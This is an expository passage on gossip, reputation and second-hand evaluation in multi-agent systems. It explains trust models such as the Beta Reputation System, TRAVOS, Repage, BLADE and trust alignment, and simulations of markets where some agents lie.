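# Gossip and second-hand information in multi-agent systems

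## First-hand and second-hand information about other agents

In the study of multi-agent systems, gossip means passing on an evaluation of an absent agent. A multi-agent system is any group of agents, whether people, firms or computer programs, that make their own decisions and have to deal with one another. Members of a small group can all watch one another, but in a large group nobody can watch everyone, so much of what an agent believes about the others comes from what other agents have told it. Economists, computer scientists and social scientists have studied this largely separately. Buchegger, Mundinger and Le Boudec write in *Reputation Systems for Self-Organized Networks* that this has led to duplicated work and vocabulary that differs between fields.

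An agent can learn about another agent by dealing with it, watching it, or hearing about it. Dealing with it and watching it give first-hand evidence. Anything an agent hears from another agent is second-hand, however honest or detailed the report is.

### A buyer among unknown sellers

A buyer may need a machine part but have never dealt with any of the several sellers who offer it. It can inspect the part only after paying, but it can ask other buyers about the sellers. Researchers on trust between software agents often use this situation. *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) builds its model around buying agents that question other buyers. *Repage* (Sabater, Paolucci and Conte, 2006), which describes a program that manages an agent's evaluations of others, starts from a buyer who knows that a certain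 agent sells what she needs but knows nothing about its quality.

Suppose a former customer of one seller has bought from it four times. Three parts came on time and one came late. The customer tells a colleague that the seller is fairly reliable, and the colleague tells the buyer. The seller is the target, the agent being evaluated. The former customer is the evaluator, who formed the judgement, and the colleague is the informant, who passes it on. If the buyer had spoken to the former customer directly, the evaluator and informant would have been the same agent, and the buyer could have asked what "fairly reliable" meant.

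Second-hand information saves the buyer time. Buchegger and colleagues note that the more of it an agent uses, the faster it arrives at an estimate of someone's behaviour. The buyer can also judge a seller it has never tried, and if that seller is a cheat, it can learn this from another buyer's loss instead of its own. Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017), in *Reputation for Complex Societies*, describe this as most of the benefit of evaluating someone without the drawbacks of dealing with them.

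In an experiment reported in *How Effective are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) found that trade was substantially more efficient when traders could see feedback from others than when they could not. The feedback market still had a kind of public goods problem that was absent when the same people traded with each other repeatedly, so feedback did not fully replace familiarity.

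Sim-Norm, a simulation that Giardini and colleagues review, separates an agent's own experience from what it hears from others. Agents moved around a grid looking for food. Some followed a norm against attacking an agent that was eating its own food, while others, the cheaters, attacked any eater weaker than themselves. Remembering who had cheated gave the norm-followers no significant advantage. When they could also tell one another, they did as well as the cheaters, provided the two groups were similar in size. This benefit disappeared once cheaters began to bluff and over-favourable errors spread through the population.

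A buyer that relies on second-hand information cannot check it, because it was not there when the parts arrived. Asking other agents does not solve this, since the buyer cannot check their answers either. Giardini and colleagues give an example in which an informant tells a buyer that a seller is very good. The buyer does not know how far to rely on the informant, so it asks six other agents about the informant. Three opinions are favourable and three are unfavourable, and the buyer ends up placing a small, low-risk order to judge the seller for itself.

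In this case, an agent can also be evaluated both as a seller and as an informant. Sabater and colleagues keep the two evaluations separate because a good seller may be a poor informant.

### Image, reputation and merged rating

Sabater and colleagues distinguish between image and reputation. An image is an evaluation of a target that the agent itself believes. A reputation is the agent's belief that an evaluation of the target is circulating, whether or not the agent agrees with it. They see no contradiction when a buyer has a good image of a seller after a satisfactory order but also knows that people say the seller cheats.

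Much of the engineering literature uses "reputation" to mean a single number that combines an agent's own experience with what others have told it. "Merged rating" is a clearer name for this. Buchegger and colleagues, for instance, define reputation as an estimate of someone's actual quality, and have each agent compute it from both its own observations and other agents' reports.

The simplest rating of this numerical kind comes from counting. After s good experiences and f bad ones, the expected chance that the target will behave well next time is

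(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) and *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) both use this formula. It assumes that the seller has a true rate of good behaviour between 0 and 1, which the buyer does not know. Before any purchase, the buyer treats every possible rate as equally likely. Each good purchase then shifts the weight towards high rates, and each bad one shifts it towards low rates. The resulting curve is called a beta distribution, and the formula gives its average. In effect, the buyer starts with one imaginary good purchase and one imaginary bad one.

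With no experience, the buyer gives every seller 1/2 and has no reason to prefer one to another. The former customer, with three good purchases and one bad, gets (3 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 2) = 4/6, or about 0.67. This is lower than the raw share of 0.75 because four purchases are little evidence. Seven good purchases and one bad would give 0.8.

A rating of 0.67 can stand for very different amounts of evidence. Teacy and colleagues therefore compute a second figure, the confidence, which is the probability that the true rate lies within a chosen margin of the rating. For a margin of 0.1 their definition gives these values:

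| Good purchases | Bad purchases | Rating | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 27% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 39% |
| 39 | 19 | 0.67 | 90% |

In their system, an agent asks others only when its confidence falls below a set minimum. An agent with plenty of first-hand evidence has little to gain from asking, perhaps too little to justify the extra communication and the risk of a misleading answer.

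The buyer merges reports by adding up the counts. If it has made one good purchase itself and hears that the former customer made three good purchases and one bad one, the totals are four good and one bad, and the rating is 5/7, or 0.71. Five purchases of its own with the same results would give the same rating, so anyone who later sees only the 0.71 cannot tell how much of it came from hearsay. Jøsang and Ismail note that adding the counts is valid only if the reports are independent, which among other things rules out counting the same report twice.

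Teacy and colleagues also say when other agents' counts are as good as a buyer's own. The seller must behave the same way towards every buyer, the informants must report accurately and truthfully, and they must sort purchases into good and bad as the buyer would. The researchers do not expect the first two conditions to hold across a broad range of situations, and the third seems no more likely to.

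### The donation game and indirect reciprocity

Mathematical work on the subject mostly uses a simpler setting than the market, called the donation game. Two players meet, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can give up an amount c so that the recipient gains a larger amount b, or it can refuse, in which case neither gains anything. In a single meeting the donor does better to refuse. If the same two players kept meeting, the recipient could return the favour, which is direct reciprocity. Indirect reciprocity means helping those known to have helped others, so that the return comes from a third party. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, showed for a simple version of the game that such helping can be stable against players who never help only if q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing the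 other player's record. If the donor gives up a tenth of what the recipient gains, a player must know the record of more than one partner in ten. In simulations where about ten random onlookers saw each act, cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population on average in groups of 20, but only 18 per cent in groups of 100. Onlookers have first-hand evidence, but talk can bring the same information to players who saw nothing, and Nowak and Sigmund suggest that human language helped this kind of cooperation for that reason.

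Two terms from neighbouring fields can cause confusion. Nowak and Sigmund give each player an "image score", which starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. In their basic model, every player knows everyone's score. The score is a tally of acts, not an image in the sense of a judgement that one agent holds and another might dispute. A player who refuses to help a persistent cheat loses a point just as it would for refusing anyone else. A "gossip protocol", in computer networking, is a way of copying data in which each machine repeatedly passes what it holds to a few others until all of them have it, without evaluating any other machine.

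### Three ways a report can be wrong

The buyer in the example hears that a seller is fairly reliable, orders the part, and receives it a week late. This could be bad luck, since a seller with a true rate of 0.67 fails one time in three. But the report may also have misled the buyer in three different ways.

Second-hand information may be a lie. An informant on good terms with a seller has a reason to overstate the seller's record, and a competitor has a reason to understate it. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had built up partly by rating each other favourably. The buyer grew suspicious, and the sale fell through at the last moment.

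A report may also be wrong because someone made an honest mistake. The former customer may have blamed the seller for a delay the courier caused, or credited it with a delivery another firm made. Buchegger and colleagues describe the same difficulty in wireless networks, where a device that deliberately discards its neighbours' data can be hard to distinguish from one caught in congestion. Current models of the donation game, such as the one in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025), include a small probability that an assessment is reversed. If the seller delivers on time 90 per cent of the time and customers misjudge one delivery in ten, the expected share of favourable reports is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Collecting more of these reports brings the buyer's estimate closer to 0.82 rather than to the true rate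 of 0.9.

The third possibility is that the judgement is true but the buyer misapplies it. The former customer may have ordered standard parts with a fortnight to spare, and the seller may be fairly reliable for orders like that. The seller may give regular customers priority over new ones, or it may have been punctual last year but have lost its best staff since. Or the customer may count a part as good if it fits, and hardly notice the delivery date. The eBay fraud had an element of this too, since the men had also made some honest sales beforehand. Favourable reports of those sales would have been accurate, but no guide to what the men would do when the price was high enough.

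The buyer often cannot tell from the ratings alone which of these has happened. In an example from Regan and colleagues, a buyer knows from ten purchases that one seller is nearly always on time. Another buyer, acting as adviser, reports that it is usually unsatisfied with this seller and usually satisfied with a second one, which the first buyer has never tried. The adviser may be lying about both sellers. It may also care only about the condition of the goods, and the seller whose goods arrive in the best condition may happen to be slow. Without having to decide between these explanations, their system learns that "satisfied" from this adviser tends to go with late delivery, so it expects the second seller to be late. It can learn this only because the buyer has first-hand evidence about a seller the adviser has also rated, and the buyer who needs a part by the end of the week has no such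 evidence.

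## How an evaluation spreads when few believe it

The former customer who called a seller fairly reliable had bought from that seller and believed what it told its colleague. Much talk about absent agents has no such source, or none that a listener could find. An informant who tells the buyer "people say that seller cheats" is claiming only that people say this, so it can be sincere even if it believes the seller is honest.

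Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci based the theory of reputation in their 2002 book, *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, on this difference. According to Squazzoni's review of the book, they found that game theory modeled the agent that has a reputation but left out the agents that give it one by talking. In 2006, Sabater and colleagues restated the theory in enough detail to program it.

### From image to reputation

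Suppose the buyer has paid the seller, T, for a part that has not arrived. The buyer now has an image of T as a cheat. It holds this evaluation itself, based on its own experience, and will have to revise it if the part arrives next week.

Suppose instead that the buyer has never dealt with T, but Ada, Ben and Carl have each said they think T cheats. Sabater and colleagues call the resulting belief a shared evaluation, meaning that the buyer believes certain identified agents agree about T. This belief does not include the buyer's own judgement of T, but Sabater and colleagues expect an agent to adopt a shared evaluation as its own fairly readily, especially if it considers those agents good informants. The buyer can also ask Ada what T did.

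Ada, Ben and Carl may instead have said only that there is talk of T cheating. The buyer then has a shared voice, which is a belief that all three would report such talk if asked. The buyer still has three names, but they no longer belong to people who have judged T. Ada may think the talk is nonsense, and if the buyer asks her what T did, she can at most name whoever told her.

In the last step, the buyer stops thinking of particular people and comes to believe that most people in the trade would agree that there is such talk. This is reputation in the full sense. Sabater and colleagues describe the step as generalization and loss of reference, because a vague group replaces a definite set of people. Their definition sets no minimum number of informants, so a buyer could presumably generalize from three people to "most people" and be wrong about how widespread the talk is.

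| Step | What the buyer believes | Who stands behind the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Image | T cheats | The buyer |
| Shared evaluation | Ada, Ben and Carl think T cheats | Ada, Ben and Carl |
| Shared voice | Ada, Ben and Carl will say there is talk that T cheats | Nobody, though three known people confirm the talk |
| Reputation | People say T cheats | Nobody, and no known person confirms the talk |

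A reputation differs from an image in what makes it true, so it is not just a weak or uncertain image. An image of T as a cheat is true if T cheats. Quattrociocchi and Conte point out in *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments* (2011) that a reputation is true if the evaluation really is widespread, whether or not it is accurate. If Ada invents the claim that people call T a cheat, her claim is false at first, because nobody does. Once twenty people have repeated it, the same claim is true, even though T's behaviour hasn't changed.

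Conte and her colleagues have sometimes used a stricter definition, under which a reputation must have believers. Giardini and colleagues write that if we say John has a very good reputation as a dentist, we assume that someone believes he is good, that an indefinite number of people share this belief, and that he does have some skill. Yet they also describe "memetic agents", who can pass on an evaluation without believing it. The 2006 definition is more useful for the cases in this section because it leaves open whether anyone believes the evaluation.

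### Believing, acting and passing on

An agent that hears that T cheats has to decide whether to believe it, whether to act on it, and whether to repeat it. The theory treats these as separate decisions. A buyer may believe that T cheats and still order from T because nobody else has the part in stock. Another buyer may think T is honest but refuse to pay in advance, because T could go out of business if customers who believe the talk leave. An agent may also repeat what it does not believe, as in an example from Sabater and colleagues, "I like that guy, but others say he is a cheater".

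The informant need not have a stake either. Giardini and colleagues distinguish the evaluators of a target from the beneficiaries, whose interests depend on how the target behaves. In their example of afternoon television for children, the children are the beneficiaries, the adults who look after them are the evaluators, and the writers and broadcasters are the targets. Someone with no children and no television could still tell a neighbour that people say the programmes have got worse.

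Experiments with people give some support to the distinction between image and reputation. In *Fooling Them, Not Me?*, Mariconda, Pizzetti and colleagues (2026) report three studies of how fake news affects judgements of organisations. Fake news damaged participants' beliefs about how others judged an organisation more than it damaged their own judgement of it, and the damage was greater when the organisation started with a good reputation.

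The separation was not complete, however. Participants' own judgements adapted to what they thought others believed, and this affected how they intended to behave towards the organisation. Conte and Paolucci's theory allows for this, since an agent may accept an evaluation it has heard, but it treats acceptance as a decision. People may drift towards what everyone else seems to think without deciding much. If artificial agents drift in the same way, a rumour that few believe at first could gain believers as it spreads.

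### What the speaker has to answer for

When Ada says "T cheats", she commits herself to the claim. The buyer can ask how she knows. If the buyer orders from T anyway and the part arrives on time, Ada looks careless or dishonest, and T may ask why she is spreading lies. She is less exposed to all of this if she says "people say T cheats", because she has claimed only that there is talk, and a good delivery from T doesn't disprove that. Quattrociocchi and Conte describe the difference as one of commitment and responsibility, since a speaker who reports what people say neither vouches for the evaluation nor answers for the consequences of passing it on.

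T is also worse off. It can dispute an accusation from Ada by producing a delivery note, but when the accusation comes only from "people", T has no one to send the note to and may not know about the talk. Giardini and colleagues compare reputation to the scarlet letter that Hawthorne's heroine wears sewn to her clothes, but they consider reputation more powerful because the person who carries it may not be able to see it.

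Because a rumour is easy to repeat, it can travel a long way among people who doubt it. Suppose everyone who repeats the story that T cheats tells three new people, and only one listener in five believes it. If only believers repeat it, each teller produces 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 new tellers on average, and the story soon dies out. Now suppose half of the doubters also pass it on, as something people say. Three listeners in five then become tellers, so each teller produces 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 new ones on average. Starting from one person, the fifth round has about 19 new tellers, and two thirds of them do not believe the story. A real group would eventually run out of new listeners, but by then most of its members would have heard the story.

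People who doubt an evaluation may still have reasons to pass it on. Giardini and colleagues suggest that sharing talk about others marks the speaker as a member of the group and is an easy way to gain some standing. Some people go further and say plainly false things to show which side they are on, a motive that *How online misinformation works* (2025) discusses in connection with conspiracy theories.

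An agent may also repeat an accusation it doubts, as a precaution. Conte and Paolucci examined this by adding errors to Sim-Norm, the grid world of food-seekers described earlier. A norm-follower could mistake a cheat for a fellow norm-follower when the cheat had selfish reasons for not attacking. Agents accepted information only from those they believed to be norm-followers, chose at random when neighbours contradicted each other, and sometimes made copying errors. Squazzoni reports that undeserved good reputations gave the cheats a considerable advantage, whereas undeserved bad ones did the norm-followers little harm. Conte and Paolucci drew from this the rule of thumb that agents should pass on bad news even if it is uncertain, but good news only if it is certain.

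It is doubtful whether the rule applies in other settings, because it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If ninety-nine sellers in a hundred are bad, a buyer who believes false praise for one of them makes one disappointing purchase, but every buyer who believes a false accusation against the good seller loses the only supplier worth having.

Liars have the most to gain from the impersonal form ("people say"). Sabater and colleagues advise anyone who wants to deceive others about someone's reputation to report it as a rumour, whatever the speaker believes. This is still a lie if no such rumour exists, but it is hard to expose. When an informant states its own image of a seller, the program Repage compares this with the buyer's later experience and raises or lowers its opinion of the informant. It makes no such comparison when the informant reports a reputation, so a false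 report of this kind doesn't lower its opinion of the liar.

A liar may gain this safety without becoming much less convincing, because listeners may not discount a rumour as much as they should. *How online misinformation works* does note a trade-off between a speaker's persuasiveness and reputation. But Dolan (2019), in *People are strongly influenced by gossip even when it is explicitly untrustworthy*, reports on research in the journal *Emotion* in which qualifiers such as "allegedly" did little to reduce the effect of negative information on how likeable a person seemed. If that is typical, the qualifier protects the speaker much better than the target.

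### A market with liars and retaliation

Conte, Paolucci and their colleagues used a simulated market to study whether all this unchecked talk does a group more good than harm. Quattrociocchi and Conte describe how it works. In each turn, every buyer asks one other agent for information, answers any questions put to it, and makes one purchase. Each seller offers goods of constant quality, between 1 and 100, from a limited stock. When the stock runs out, the seller leaves and a similar one arrives under a new identity, so nobody knows it.

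Buyers keep searching because stock is limited. If good sellers never ran out, each buyer would eventually find one, stay there, and have no further use for information. The limit also gives buyers a reason not to share what they know, because every customer they send to a good seller leaves less stock for themselves.

Pinyol, Paolucci and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond Accuracy. Reputation for Partner selection with Lies and Retaliation*, modelled a simple market with liars and the possibility of retaliation. Their agents used Repage to track images and reputations. Informants could pass on only their own images in one version of the market, but could also pass on reputations in the other. When good sellers were scarce, buyers found them faster if they could exchange reputations as well as images.

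Second-hand information is more useful when good sellers are scarce. Suppose that 25 buyers face 100 sellers, only one of which is good. A buyer choosing at random would find it once in 100 turns on average, but the chance that at least one of the 25 finds it in a given turn is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent. News of the discovery is therefore very useful to the other 24, provided it reaches them quickly, because a seller with 50 parts would run out in two turns if all 25 buyers ordered one each turn. If half the sellers were good, a buyer choosing at random would succeed half the time and have much less to learn from others.

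Quattrociocchi and Conte looked more closely at the search in a market with 15 buyers and 100 sellers. Average quality eventually reached the same level with and without reputation, but it rose faster with reputation. The number of good sellers that buyers discovered was much less steady when they could exchange only images. Quattrociocchi and Conte attribute the waves in this number to buyers crowding around a good seller until its stock ran out and they had to start a slow new search.

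### How many liars it takes

Quattrociocchi, Paolucci and Conte (2009), in *On the effects of informational cheating on social evaluations*, looked more closely at false information, again with agents that used Repage. Once a substantial number of agents lied, the quality that buyers achieved through reputation fell seriously. Quattrociocchi and Conte's later overview of the group's work compares populations ranging from no liars to only liars. Lying affected quality more when reputations circulated than when only images did. Quality was still higher with reputation until liars made up about 60 per cent of the population, after which it was lower.

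Their explanation is that reputation brings information to more buyers sooner, whether it is true or false. This helps while most informants are truthful, but when most are lying, a market in which people say less does better. Repage's lenient treatment of rumours may have contributed, since a buyer cannot learn to avoid an informant whose false reports never count against it.

A threshold around one half is unsurprising. Suppose that liars always say the opposite of the truth and that a buyer believes every report. With 40 per cent liars, six reports in ten are right. With 50 per cent, a report is no better than chance, and with 60 per cent the buyer would do better to believe the opposite. Buyers in the simulations could also rely on their own purchases, which may be why reputation stayed useful a little beyond 50 per cent.

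The limit of nearly 60 per cent liars may not hold in every community, because the simple calculation behind it treats all lies as equally harmful. Much smaller numbers of liars could do a lot of damage if they agreed to praise one bad seller or accuse the only good one. Agents that can easily create new identities could also make themselves a majority.

### How much the assumptions contribute

Pinyol and colleagues compared the two markets on the assumption that agents fear retaliation. An informant who states an image is its identifiable source, so the agents it misleads know whom to blame. This discourages liars, but it can also silence honest agents. After a single purchase, a buyer may have a useful opinion of a seller but keep it to itself in case the next customer has a different experience. Reputation has no identifiable source, so this fear does not stop agents from passing it on.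 Pinyol and colleagues present the model as a contest between fear of retaliation, which inhibits the spread of images, and reputation's lack of an identifiable source, which can make it inaccurate.

The two markets therefore differed both in the form of the reports and in how much information agents were willing to share. Buyers in the second market could exchange everything that buyers in the first could, plus rumours, so it is not surprising that they found rare sellers sooner. The simulation also shows that, under these conditions, the extra information was worth having even though nobody had checked it. This result is useful, but narrower than the claim that reputation works better than image.

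Giardini and colleagues say the same simulation showed that social knowledge soon stops circulating if agents transmit only their own evaluations. That finding, too, depends partly on how readily the agents fall silent. If informants could share their own evaluations without fear, more of them would, and the market without reputation might catch up with the market that has it.

The results on uncertainty are also hard to interpret. Quattrociocchi and Conte measured uncertainty by counting how often agents answered "I don't know" when asked about a target. Over 100 turns, these answers rose and stayed high when only images circulated. When reputations circulated as well, they began to fall after a while, as bad reputations spread. But an agent that has learned to answer "people say T is bad" may know no more about T than one that answers "I don't know". The quality of agents' purchases is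 therefore better evidence of whether they were better informed.

Giardini and colleagues review SOCRATE, a later model by Giardini, Conte, Paolucci and others that produced a similar result in a different setting. It represents an industrial district with three layers of firms: leading firms that make the final product, their suppliers, and the suppliers of raw materials. Firms look for suppliers of above-average quality, and can either test one themselves or ask other firms in their layer, but not both at once. At the same percentages of cheating, product quality was higher when firms exchanged reputations than when they exchanged images. In a version with harsher competition for good partners, the district's profits were also higher when firms exchanged reputations.

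This makes it less likely that the advantage was peculiar to one market. It does not test the assumption about retaliation, because SOCRATE includes that assumption too. Firms that passed on an image revealed the source and risked retaliation, while in the reputation condition nobody could retaliate against a dishonest informant.

The assumption is at least plausible. eBay ratings are heavily skewed towards the positive, and Sabater and colleagues suggest that users have settled into a "courtesy equilibrium", in which they rate one another leniently. Fear of a bad rating in return would produce this, but so would ordinary politeness. It seems less certain that saying "people say" protects an informant as much as it does in the models. In a small trade, T may be as angry with Ada for repeating the story as if she had started it.

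A stricter test would vary fear of retaliation and the form of the report separately. One market could let agents state their images without risk. Another could let them pass on second-hand reports with the evaluator's name attached, so that Ada would tell a buyer that Ben had bought from T and thought it a cheat. Ada would still not be vouching for T's behaviour, and information would still spread beyond those who had dealt with T, but the buyer would know whom to ask. If buyers in this market found good sellers as quickly as those who relied on anonymous rumour, the advantage would come from letting agents repeat what they have heard, and agents could have that advantage while keeping track of who believed each evaluation.

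## What a report loses with its evaluator and its context

If Ada tells a buyer that Ben thinks T is unreliable, the buyer knows whom to ask, but not what Ben wanted from T. An evaluation of T depends on what T did, in which role and on what task, when and for whom, and on the evaluator's standard. A listener cannot work these out from "T is unreliable" alone.

### One record, two verdicts

Suppose a repair workshop has bought ten parts from T. Nine were flawless, but only three arrived within a day. The workshop has customers waiting, so it counts a purchase as good only if the part arrives that quickly. That makes three good purchases and seven bad ones, and the counting formula introduced earlier gives T a rating of (3 + 1) / (3 + 7 + 2), or 0.33. The workshop is being honest when it tells others that T is unreliable.

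A restorer of old machines hears this. She is in no hurry and cares only whether a part is well made. By her standard, nine of the same ten purchases were good, so she would rate T at 0.83. The workshop has also bought ten parts from another seller, R. Nine arrived within a day, so the workshop rates R at 0.83, but only five were flawless, so the restorer would rate it at 0.5. If she relies on the workshop's ratings, she will buy from R, and about half her parts will be faulty, instead of the one in ten she could expect from T.

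More evidence of the same kind wouldn't help her. After a thousand purchases with the same pattern, the workshop's rating would be an excellent estimate of how often T delivers within a day, which is not what she wants to know.

A seller's reliability also varies by task. *POYRAZ* (Şensoy, Zhang and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a seller that delivers bicycles on time but cars late. *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* (2023), a simulation study of gossip, notes that a colleague may be good at managing projects but bad at tennis. It therefore treats a reputation as one agent's opinion of another with respect to a particular action. This is more precise than a general rating, but it still leaves out when the action took place and whom it affected.

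### When a refusal is justified

"T refused to help B" sounds like a complaint about T if the listener doesn't know that B had cheated. In the donation game, Nowak and Sigmund's image scoring leaves out this context because it counts only whether an agent helped. Agents that see T's lower score may refuse to help T, and lose points themselves. An agent that wants to keep its score up therefore has a reason to help even a known cheat.

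A rule that also takes the recipient's reputation into account avoids this. In one such rule, called standing, everyone starts out good. A donor becomes bad by refusing to help a good recipient but stays good if it refuses a bad one. Any donor that helps is good. Under this rule, T can refuse B without harming its own reputation.

An observer who judges acts alone needs only the report "T refused B" to judge T, but one who uses standing also needs to know whether B was bad. If B's offence was to refuse C, that observer also needs to know whether C was bad, and so on back through earlier refusals.

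Suppose B really did cheat, but only half the group has heard about it. W has not heard, and X has. All of them use standing, and three refusals follow one another:

| What happens | Verdict of those who know B cheated | Verdict of those who do not |
|---|---|---|
| T refuses B | T is good | T is bad |
| W, who thinks T is bad, refuses T | W is bad | W is good |
| X, who thinks W is bad, refuses W | X is good | X is bad |

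The two halves of the group now disagree about T, W and X, although all three applied the same rule correctly to what they knew. If everyone had judged acts alone, the whole group would have agreed that all three were bad. That would have been no better for T, who had only refused a cheat. If the first report had included B's cheating, W would have had no reason to refuse T, and the chain of refusals would have stopped there.

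People seem to consider the situation when they can see it. *What Matters Most in Supporting Cooperation* cites experiments with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. People's evaluation of a choice depended on what else the person could have chosen. The paper also cites evidence that people judge and punish intentional harm more severely than unintentional harm. Someone who hears only "T refused B" can't take T's alternatives or intent into account.

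### Learning what another agent's ratings mean

The restorer might try to work out what the workshop means by "unreliable". BLADE, the system by Regan and colleagues that learned to read "satisfied" as a sign of late delivery, takes this approach. It describes each seller by features such as delivery time, and estimates the probability that each adviser gives a certain rating after a certain kind of delivery.

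Suppose a buyer has found that an adviser says "satisfied" after 90 per cent of late deliveries and 10 per cent of punctual ones. The adviser now says "satisfied" about a delivery from a new seller. If the buyer had thought late and punctual delivery equally likely, the chance that this one was late is now 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90 per cent. With figures of 70 and 30 per cent, it would be 70 per cent. An adviser that says "satisfied" equally often in both cases doesn't change the buyer's estimate. An adviser with the opposite taste to the buyer's is therefore as useful as one with the same taste, as long as it is consistent.

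Regan and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with 20 advisers and 22 sellers. The buyer had dealt with 11 of the sellers. Some advisers always reported the opposite of what they had observed. As the share of these advisers grew, BLADE's estimates of the unknown sellers remained just as accurate. Estimates from TRAVOS and a version of the Beta Reputation System got worse, because these systems discount or discard ratings that look unreliable. When the advisers were erratic instead of consistently reporting the opposite, BLADE had no advantage.

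The sellers in this market had only one property, so the experiment did not include advisers who cared about a different property from the buyer. The restorer has this problem, because the workshop's ratings depend on speed and she wants to know about quality. If fast sellers tend to be careless, a bad rating from the workshop is weak evidence of good quality, and BLADE could learn this. But if speed and quality are unrelated, BLADE cannot learn anything about quality from the workshop's ratings.

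BLADE can also discount older evidence by shrinking the old counts before it adds each new one. In another simulation, Regan and colleagues changed a seller's behaviour halfway through a series of ratings. The estimates recovered much faster with discounting, although they were less steady before the change.

Koster, Sabater-Mir and Schorlemmer, in *A Formalization of Trust Alignment*, argue that agents need to talk about the interactions behind their evaluations, because a shared vocabulary for trust is not enough. In an example from Koster's *Trust Alignment and Adaptation* (2012), Alice wants someone to write an introduction to her book, and Bob recommends Zack, whose articles have impressed him. Alice credits only the first author of an article, while Bob credits every author but ignores articles more than two years old. If Bob formed his opinion from articles on which Zack was second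 author, it may be of little use to Alice.

Koster's method, trust alignment, lets Alice translate Bob's evaluations into her own terms. They first find articles that both have read. For each article, Bob sends his evaluation of an author and the features of the article that mattered to him, and Alice pairs his evaluation with her own. A learning program then looks for rules that convert his evaluations into hers, such as disregarding his high marks for second authors. Alice applies these rules when Bob recommends someone whose work she does not know.

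Koster tested the method on artificial articles, with evaluations from −5 to 5. The table shows the average squared error for three pairs of agents that had 500 articles in common, 300 for learning and 200 for testing.

| Standards of the two agents | Taking the other's evaluation at face value | Always guessing one's own average | After alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly similar | 1.29 | 2.84 | 0.23 |
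| Less similar | 3.13 | 2.84 | 0.24 |
| Very different | 5.01 | 2.63 | 0.36 |

An agent that believed the other's honest evaluations did much better in the first row than one that ignored them and guessed, but worse in the second and third. For agents with similar standards, Koster, Sabater-Mir and Schorlemmer make too strong a claim in *Talking about Trust in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Systems* when they write that evaluations from agents with different trust models are meaningless without some form of alignment.

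Learning such a translation takes a lot of shared history. For the pair with very different standards, the error was still about 1.4 with 100 shared articles. A much simpler correction, by Abdul-Rahman and Hailes, calculates how far each of Bob's marks usually is from Alice's and subtracts the difference. If his fours usually correspond to her twos, she takes two off every four he gives. In a larger experiment with five agents, trust alignment began to do better than this correction only when each pair shared about 100 articles, and it kept improving until they shared about 500.

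Two buyers rarely observe the same purchase, whereas two readers may have a hundred articles in common. Koster suggests that buyers could compare similar purchases instead, though these may differ in some way neither buyer has noticed. BLADE only requires the buyer and the adviser to have dealt with the same sellers. Neither method helps a new buyer, and both have to learn again when an adviser's standards change.

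BLADE needs little bandwidth because the adviser sends only ratings. These reveal which sellers it has dealt with and how it rated them, but not what it bought. With trust alignment, Bob has to send an evaluation and a description of every shared article. Even after Alice has learned to translate his evaluations, he has to keep sending them for individual articles, because the method does not work well on an overall verdict. He can withhold details he considers private, but this makes the translation worse.

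In one experiment, trust alignment remained fairly accurate even when the other agents sent random evaluations with truthful descriptions. The program had learned to ignore the evaluations and predict Alice's verdict from the descriptions alone. This raises the question of why agents should send evaluations at all.

### Sending the experience instead of the rating

Sensoy and Yolum (2007), in *Ontology-Based Service Representation and Selection*, point out that ratings leave out the context and that readers can't tell what would have satisfied the rater. They addressed these weaknesses one at a time. Adding the context to each rating helped buyers choose better sellers only under the assumption that buyers with the same request would be satisfied by the same service. A note that the workshop had ordered a gearbox in March would not have helped the restorer, who may order the same gearbox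 in the same month and still judge it differently.

*POYRAZ* replaces ratings with records of what a buyer asked for and what it got. In one example, a buyer orders a laptop from a shop called TechnoShop in October 2007 and asks for delivery to New York within 14 days. The shop charged $700 with free shipping and delivered within seven days, but it offered no refunds or customer support. The record does not include the buyer's opinion. A reader who needs a laptop quickly will think well of the shop, but one who worries about faulty laptops may not. With such a record for each of the workshop's purchases, the restorer could count the flawless parts herself.

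This method works even if the restorer and the workshop have no shared history, provided they use the same vocabulary. The researchers supply that vocabulary as an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. But the laptop record contains thirteen values, compared with one for a rating, and someone has to store and send them all. The record also reveals the buyer's name, the city and the price. Companies willing to tell each other whether a deal went well may not want to reveal its terms.

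Koster points out that the evaluator's interests can still affect a report by determining what gets recorded. An agent that doesn't care about the colour of what it buys has no reason to remember it, but the colour may matter to another agent. Either every agent stores details that are useless to it, in case another agent asks, or the records contain only what the recording agents cared about. If the workshop inspects parts only to see whether they fit, its records may not include the finish. Some qualities are also hard to express in a shared vocabulary. One of Koster's examples is the originality of an article, which a reader can judge but cannot easily report as a fact.

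A detailed record can also be false. Şensoy and colleagues found that sharing experiences worked better than sharing ratings when buyers were honest, but failed badly when some of them lied. After they added a filter for deceptive records, buyers again chose sellers more successfully than under three rating-based systems, even when a substantial share of buyers lied.

If the restorer can talk to the workshop, trust adaptation, which Koster also proposes, may be easier. The agent that wants advice explains its goals, and the adviser redoes its evaluation with those goals in mind. The restorer would say that she cares about quality and not speed, and the workshop would remember that nine of T's ten parts were flawless. They need no purchases in common and no exchange of complete records. But the workshop must be able to explain how it reached its verdict and be willing to make the effort for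 her. She also has to reveal what she wants, which may be unwise if the workshop is a competitor. Above all, she has to be able to reach the evaluator. If the report came through several other agents, whoever told her may know only that T is unreliable.

### The informant's reason for talking

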